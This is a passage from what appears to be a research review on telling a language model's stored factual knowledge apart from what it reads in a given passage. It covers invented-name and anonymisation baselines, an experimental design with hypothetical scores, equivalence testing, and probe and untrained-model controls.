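The opposite method is to remove real facts from the training data. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a small model trained on English and continued its training on several versions of a Persian text collection. They then tested 500 facts in Persian. Each had one right answer and four wrong ones, so guessing would give 20%. The wrong answers were either close to the right one, such as other cities in the same region, or random:

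| Persian training text | Accuracy, close wrong answers | Accuracy, random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| No sentences with both subject and object | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| No sentences with the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2% | 61.4% |

Removing only the sentences that stated a fact left much of the knowledge in place, probably because the subject and object also appeared in neighbouring sentences. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference, so the loss came from the missing facts, not from having less text.

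In the first row, the model with no Persian training still scored six points above chance with close wrong answers and 11 above with random ones. Researchers who used chance (20%) as the baseline would have counted this difference as knowledge. Removing training data is also a less certain way to exclude knowledge than inventing facts, since the English training data still contained the facts tested here.

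### Models trained without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced nearly all the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training data with placeholders such as PERSON184. They trained one model on the result and a standard model of the same design on the original text. They then trained both models further on each test.

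The table gives accuracy for the standard model, then the knowledgeless one. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Model and training tokens | LAMA, no evidence | LAMA, evidence | SQuAD, no evidence | SQuAD, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-1.7B, 2.5 billion | 34.7 / 3.9 | 43.2 / 48.5 | 33.4 / 1.8 | 55.9 / 59.8 |
| Llama 3B, 2.5 billion | 40.3 / 3.8 | 46.8 / 49.8 | 39.7 / 1.9 | 50.5 / 53.9 |
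| SmolLM-1.7B, 20 billion | 33.8 / 3.7 | 38.9 / 45.6 | 27.5 / 1.9 | 49.8 / 56.7 |

The knowledgeless models recalled almost nothing, yet used evidence better than the standard ones. They also kept their general language ability. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, a 1-billion-parameter knowledgeless model averaged 65.8%, compared with 64.4% for its standard counterpart.

The knowledgeless models' low scores without evidence may not show that they lack the facts, because Cohen and colleagues normally replace the names in the test questions too, and no model could recall where "PERSON184" was born. But a standard model that they trained further on anonymised text still scored 28.5% without evidence. If it received the same questions, those questions must have been answerable from memory, and the knowledgeless models did lack the facts.

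Partial anonymisation was much less effective. Replacing half of the detected names only lowered the average score without evidence from 34.1% to 20.9%, and replacing three quarters lowered it to 9.0%. Even full anonymisation missed 10% to 13% of names and kept all numbers and dates.

A model with few stored facts can also do well when the evidence is incomplete. In one test with a search system, when the right passage was missing, the knowledgeless model scored 62.7 and the standard model scored 54.3. The knowledgeless model had little to recall, so most of its score must have come from other passages or from guessing. These models are tiny by current standards, and Cohen and colleagues do not know whether the results would hold with trillions of training tokens.

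### Weak points of invented names

Unfamiliar names may be harder for a model to process, regardless of what it knows. A tokenizer is likely to split "Kytarathia" into more pieces than "England", and *SynthWorlds* matches names by type, not by number of tokens. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), randomly splitting whole prompts into tokens lowered accuracy on TriviaQA quiz questions by 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-7B, 9.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 22.2 for OLMo-2-7B. A few oddly split names should lower accuracy less, but the differences between models suggest that the same invented passage could be a fair baseline for one model and not for another. Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by adding their placeholders to the vocabulary as whole tokens.

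The choice of invented name can also affect results. In *COMPS* (2022), older models made the same decision only about 80% of the time when one set of made-up words replaced another. Averaging over ten invented versions of each document, as in *MemoReason*, makes the result depend less on any one name. Some of the drop in performance may come from renaming itself. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) found that models of that time did worse when names were changed, using replacements that included common real names as well as arbitrary strings.

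An invented name can also contain clues to the answer. Gu and colleagues warn against replacing Tokyo with "Torioka", which still sounds Japanese. Results from Oji and colleagues show how strong such clues can be. They tested one model in Persian on facts it had learned in English, about Persian-related subjects absent from its Persian training data. Its accuracy was 55.2% when the wrong options were random but only 25.0% when they were close to the right answer. With random options, a Persian name was often enough to rule out foreign cities.

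The invented names in *SynthWorlds* also contain clues. The science fiction writer Robert Silverberg becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, who wins "The Literary Lantern" and "The Storyteller's Legacy", so a model could guess Quor's profession from the prizes. The real page gives Silverberg's native language as English and his religion as Judaism, which become Velthar and Veltharion. Because the new names are similar, a model can guess the religion from the language, which it could not do in the real version.

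Other details reveal that a text is fiction. With dates moved 39 years later, Quor wins a prize in 2043 and Crescendo joins a network in 2058. A model might therefore follow the text more closely than usual, which could contribute to the high scores on invented documents. Moving the dates earlier instead would avoid this. Kirchenbauer and colleagues exclude science fiction and fantasy, and note that Chang and colleagues' passages often involve futuristic subjects such as interstellar travel.

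Finally, an invented name may turn out to be real. One of the works that describe Crescendo is *The Midnight Library*, which is also the title of a novel by Matt Haig. Gu and colleagues told their model not to use existing names, but this is less reliable than searching for each invented name, as Tighidet and colleagues did on Wikipedia and the web. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests whether models decline to answer questions about things that do not exist, removes every candidate name that appears in a web-scale text collection. *DERELAB* (2026), a reasoning test, filters out real English words and unpronounceable strings.

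Even a name that passes every check can become known to later models, because published test data can end up in their training data. Both *SynthWorlds* and *FictionalQA* can generate fresh material automatically. The complete set of *SynthWorlds* pages and questions cost $372 to make.

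## How should a control-context experiment be designed and read?

An experiment that separates recall, copying and language ability needs real and invented facts, each presented as fluent prose and as a bare list of names. It also needs the same questions with no passage and with the answer removed from the passage. Yao and colleagues compared prose with lists, and Gu and colleagues compared real with invented facts, but neither group made both comparisons. The combined design would work on any current model that can choose from a list of answers.

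### Ten conditions

The design starts from 1,000 real facts:

1. Write a short passage that states each fact and also mentions several wrong answers of the same type.
2. Make an invented version of each passage by replacing the names, as in *SynthWorlds*, and search for every new name to check that it doesn't already exist.
3. Make a bare version of every passage by deleting everything except the names.
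4. Make a copy of all these passages without the answer.
5. Ask the same question after each passage and once with no passage. Offer ten options, including the wrong answers from the passage, so that guessing scores 0.10.

The scores in this table are hypothetical:

| Context | Real facts | Invented facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Names, answer removed | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
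| Prose, answer removed | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Names, answer included | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Prose, answer included | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Each effect is a difference between cells. The knowledge effect is Gu and colleagues' knowledge advantage gap, calculated for each kind of passage:

$$K_{\text{prose}} = 0.70 - 0.45 = 0.25, \qquad K_{\text{names}} = 0.64 - 0.41 = 0.23$$

The wording effect is the advantage of prose over names for the same kind of fact:

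$$W_{\text{real}} = 0.70 - 0.64 = 0.06, \qquad W_{\text{invented}} = 0.45 - 0.41 = 0.04$$

The interaction is the amount by which the knowledge effect changes when the prose goes. Subtracting the wording effects gives the same number:

$$K_{\text{prose}} - K_{\text{names}} = W_{\text{real}} - W_{\text{invented}} = 0.02$$

In this example, the model does much better on real facts with or without prose. Prose helps a little, about equally for both kinds of fact, so it probably helps the model read the passage more than it helps it recall facts.

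The other rows support this interpretation. With no passage, the model is at chance on invented facts, so the questions do not reveal their answers. Prose without the answer raises that score only to 0.12, so the passages contain few clues. Adding the answer raises it to 0.45, and that gain must come from reading the passage. Scores without the answer could fall below chance, because a model that copies would pick one of the wrong names still in the passage.

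The knowledge effect is 0.32 without a passage but 0.25 with the full prose, although the model has stored the same facts in both cases. The effect is smaller with the prose because the passage supplies some answers the model could have recalled anyway. The knowledge effect within a passage therefore measures what stored facts add to reading, and it will usually understate how many facts the model has stored.

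### Ceilings and unfamiliar names

A model that reads very well can make stored knowledge look unimportant. Suppose a model has stored half of the real facts, and finds the answer 96% of the time in prose and 80% of the time in a list. It misses a real fact only if both recall and reading fail. If these failures are independent, its scores on real facts are:

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.98 \ \text{(prose)}, \qquad 1 - 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.90 \ \text{(names)}$$

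The knowledge effect is then 0.02 in prose and 0.10 in lists. Deleting the prose seems to make stored knowledge five times as important, but only because the prose left so few errors for recall to correct. Dividing the knowledge effect by the error rate on invented facts removes this distortion:

$$\frac{\text{real} - \text{invented}}{1 - \text{invented}}$$

This gives 50% in both cases. In the main example it gives 45% for prose and 39% for names, a gap of six points instead of two. The size of an interaction depends on the scale, so researchers should choose the scale before they have results. They should also make the passages hard enough to keep every score well below 1.

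Unfamiliar names can instead make stored knowledge look more important than it is, if a model copies them less reliably than familiar ones. To measure this, researchers could add invented facts about people with ordinary names, such as "Laura Bennett chairs the Millbrook Chess Club". If these scored 0.57 in prose, name familiarity would explain 0.12 of the 0.25 knowledge effect, and stored facts would explain the remaining 0.13. Matching the number of tokens in real and invented names would also help.

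### Testing whether two contexts are equivalent

An ordinary significance test cannot support the claim that deleting the prose leaves the knowledge effect unchanged. It tests for a difference, and a small enough experiment will miss even a large one. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. None came with an advance statement of how large a difference would count as negligible.

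An equivalence test uses that number as its margin. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks whether the difference is reliably below the margin and reliably above minus the margin. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between these two limits.

The test needs to know how many individual facts changed from right to wrong or back. These counts are also hypothetical:

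| Facts | Right only with prose | Right only with names | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 110 | 50 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 invented | 90 | 50 | 0.04 |

The standard error of a wording effect depends on the share of facts that changed, $d$, the effect itself, $W$, and the number of facts, $n$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - W^2}{n}}$$

This gives 0.0125 for the real facts and 0.0118 for the invented ones. If the two sets vary independently, the standard error of the interaction is:

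$$\sqrt{0.0125^2 + 0.0118^2} \approx 0.017$$

The 90% confidence interval for the interaction is then:

$$0.02 \pm 1.645 \times 0.017 \approx [-0.008,\ 0.048]$$

The two contexts pass the equivalence test with a margin of 0.05, a fifth of the knowledge effect in prose, but fail with a margin of 0.03. The ordinary test finds no significant difference (p ≈ 0.24) whichever margin the researcher chose. With only 200 facts of each kind, the same scores would give an interval from −0.043 to 0.083. The interaction would still not be significant, but it could be as large as eight points.

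Contexts with equivalent knowledge effects can still differ in other ways. The wording effect for real facts has a 90% interval from 0.039 to 0.081, so the prose did help.

Researchers have to fix the margin beforehand because it can decide the result. Of the ten pairs of model designs compared in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five passed with a margin of 0.02 in loss and all ten passed with 0.03. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale on the grounds that it equals about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and is smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters. The paper also reports results for margins of 5 and 7.

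Researchers who have not set an equivalence margin can still report which effects their data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this without treating the result as proof of equivalence. In very large experiments, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reports the narrowest margin its data could support.

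Singh also gives a formula for planning the number of items, with an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $m$ is the margin. For the interaction, $d$ is the sum of the two shares of changed facts, 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.30. A margin of 0.05 requires about 740 facts of each kind, 0.03 requires about 2,060, and 0.01 requires about 18,500. A true difference above zero would raise all these numbers.

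### Pairing, shuffles and question wordings

These calculations require a record of each fact's result in each condition. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of reasoning and tool use, had 5,000 results per condition but had not linked them across conditions, so its equivalence test could use only the averages of three runs.

Paired tests also need fewer items. Across the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, they typically needed about a quarter as many as unpaired tests. Paired records can also show changes that cancel out in the average. In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed and original models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different items right. A report on control contexts should therefore give the share of facts whose results changed as well as the difference in scores.

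Random contexts need several shuffles of each list, perhaps 20, with the scores averaged for each fact before any test. Treating 20 shuffles of 1,000 facts as 20,000 independent facts would make the confidence interval far too narrow. The results should also include the spread between shuffles, to show how unstable the scores are. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated a random control ten times for each of three trained copies of a model. On a task with two possible answers, the average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, so a single unlucky shuffle could not explain the result.

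Presenting each complete list at once would keep the set of names the same in every shuffle.

Rewording the question can reverse a result, so each condition should use the same set of wordings, preferably five or more. Prins and colleagues averaged results over four wordings and two presentation orders for every pair of sentences. Order mattered even in their simplest check, which compared a list of nonsense words with a list containing one real word. Accuracy was high when the all-nonsense list came first and fell when it came second.

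Using several wordings also gives a better measure of confidence. Kissling and colleagues used five templates per relation and averaged the model's confidence in its chosen answer, counting zero for any template that produced a different answer. Compared with a single template, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by more than two thirds for Qwen3.5-9B and by more than half for BERT-large. Researchers should still report results for each wording separately, because an average could hide an effect that appears with only one wording.

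### Restoring length, distance and negation

Deleting the prose also changes a passage's length and spacing. Adding these back one at a time, before the prose itself, shows how much each contributes:

| Version | Length | Gaps between names | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | short | closed | no |
| Filler before the names | restored | closed | no |
| Filler in place of the deleted words | restored | restored | no |
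| Original passage | original | original | yes |

The changes between successive rows estimate the effects of length, distance and the prose itself, in that order. O'Connor and Andreas put padding at the beginning of their shortened contexts, as in the second row. Masked padding, which the model ignores, would not usefully restore the length, so an experiment on an existing model needs visible filler. Models respond differently to the same filler, so it is worth trying at least two kinds and measuring both in the model's own tokens.

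The answer should also appear in the same range of positions in every condition. Fouilhé and colleagues combined a false statement about a capital with 512 tokens of true statements about other capitals. Pythia 1.4B favoured the false capital in 29.6% of cases when the false statement came first and in 7.8% when it was in the middle.

The simplest way to handle negation is to write passages without it. With existing clinical notes, researchers can list the symptoms and keep the negation with each negated one, as in "no heartburn, no sick feeling, discolored nasal discharge, postnasal drip". If several symptoms in the note share one "no", each would need its own in the list. Comparing this list with one that omits the negations would measure the effect of negation without the rest of the prose.

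Some models may ignore the restored words. In the denial test by Fouilhé and colleagues, adding "not" lowered the share of answers naming the false capital by 42 percentage points for Pythia 12B but hardly changed it for Pythia 160M. A similar short test would show whether negation is worth restoring for a given model.

### Random labels for trained classifiers

Some experiments train a small classifier, also called a probe, to read facts from a model's internal states. A trained classifier may score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A classifier can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word.

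They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity. These are their results for identifying parts of speech from the internal states of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

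All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units can memorise almost any set of labels, so its score is the weakest evidence about ELMo. High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's score, but it does not show that the model uses the information when it answers.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task as unlike real language because a simple lookup table can solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the classifier read the internal states of an untrained model. The control score therefore depends on the model's internal states as well as on the classifier.

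Selectivity can be misleadingly low or high. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), it was negative for two grammatical tasks because the classifier could identify words more easily than sentence structure. For tasks on short phrases, the test phrases had not appeared in training, so the classifier could not have memorised their random labels. Its control score was below zero, and subtracting that score made selectivity higher than the score on the real task.

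Tests of stored facts often use subjects that differ from the training subjects. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that word-based control tasks are unsuitable in such cases.

A control based on position would be more useful for lists of names. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained classifiers to predict success from a model's internal states. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a classifier could have done well by learning position alone. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position preserved those rates, and all 50 classifiers did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. In the knowledge-sorted context, the target is always first, so this control would show whether a classifier had learned only the target's position.

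Shuffling all the labels freely is a weaker test. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), it lowered average accuracy on a three-way task to 33.2%, about chance, compared with 69% to 91% for the real labels. That rules out some errors in the procedure, but not a shortcut such as position, because a free shuffle also breaks the link between the shortcut and the labels.

### Untrained models

The other older control repeats the experiment on a model with random weights, which cannot have stored any facts. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) used it to check its own method, OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of a cloze template with lists of numbers and adjusts them on other facts about the same relation. OptiPrompt raised BERT-base's LAMA score from 31.1% with handwritten templates to 48.6%.

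On a slightly smaller set of questions, the method scored 50.8% with the trained BERT and 19.9% with an untrained one. The untrained model's correct answers had to come from the facts used for tuning, and nearly all of them were the most common answer for a relation, such as "Antarctica" for continents.

BERT may have stored some of the facts that a tuned prompt can guess, so subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not give the share of facts it has stored. Zhong and colleagues instead divided LAMA into easy facts, which at least one of three simple models could predict from the tuning data, and hard facts, which none of them could. OptiPrompt scored 75.6% on the easy facts, compared with 41.5% for handwritten templates. On the hard facts it scored 33.0%, compared with 24.3%. Much of the improvement therefore came from facts that could be predicted from the tuning data, but the gain on hard facts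 suggests that OptiPrompt was also better at retrieving facts BERT had stored. Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts may be predictable in ways their three models missed.

A method can score zero on an untrained model and still push a trained one toward the most common answer. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, got nothing right with the untrained BERT, but with the trained BERT its prompts for six relations produced each relation's most common answer more than 95% of the time.

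*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this control into a significance test. The test repeats the analysis on $B$ untrained copies of the model and counts how many do at least as well as the trained one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of untrained copies that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 untrained copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The paper applied the test to classifiers that use BERT's internal states to judge whether a film review is positive. Classifiers using the trained model's states easily beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from classifiers using the untrained copies' states at any layer. Random weights evidently preserve enough information about the input words for a classifier to use.

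The result also depends on which weights the researchers randomise. When they keep the trained word vectors and randomise the rest, the test measures only what the later layers add. In the same paper, the word vectors of a small Pythia model already explained about 45% of the variation in places' locations.

An experiment that only involves questioning a model, without tuning it or training a classifier, has little need for either of these controls. An untrained model has not learned to read a passage, so it cannot replace invented facts as a baseline for copying.

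### What each pattern of results permits

The table applies when the researcher fixed the margin in advance and, except where noted, no score is close to 1 or to chance.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Without a passage, real facts score above chance and invented facts score at chance | The model has stored some of the facts or can guess them from real names; close wrong options help to tell which |
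| With a passage, real and invented facts both score near 1 | The model can answer by reading; the result does not show how much it has stored |
| Real facts keep the same advantage in prose and in lists, within the margin | The advantage does not depend much on prose; it supports stored knowledge if familiar names cannot explain it |
| Prose helps real and invented facts equally | Something in the prose helps reading, such as wording, spacing or negation |
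| Prose helps only real facts | The prose may help the model recall facts, or may contain clues that only work with real names |
| Removing the answer returns scores to the level without a passage | The passage helped mainly by supplying the answer |
| With the answer removed, both real and invented facts still gain from the passage | The remaining text gives clues to the answer |
| With the answer removed, only real facts gain | The text probably prompts recall, although it may combine with other stored facts to imply the answer |
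| The difference is not significant, but its interval extends beyond the margin | None; the experiment needs more facts |
| Scores vary widely between shuffles or question wordings | The result holds only for the versions tested |
| A tuned prompt or classifier does equally well on an untrained model | The score is not evidence of stored facts |
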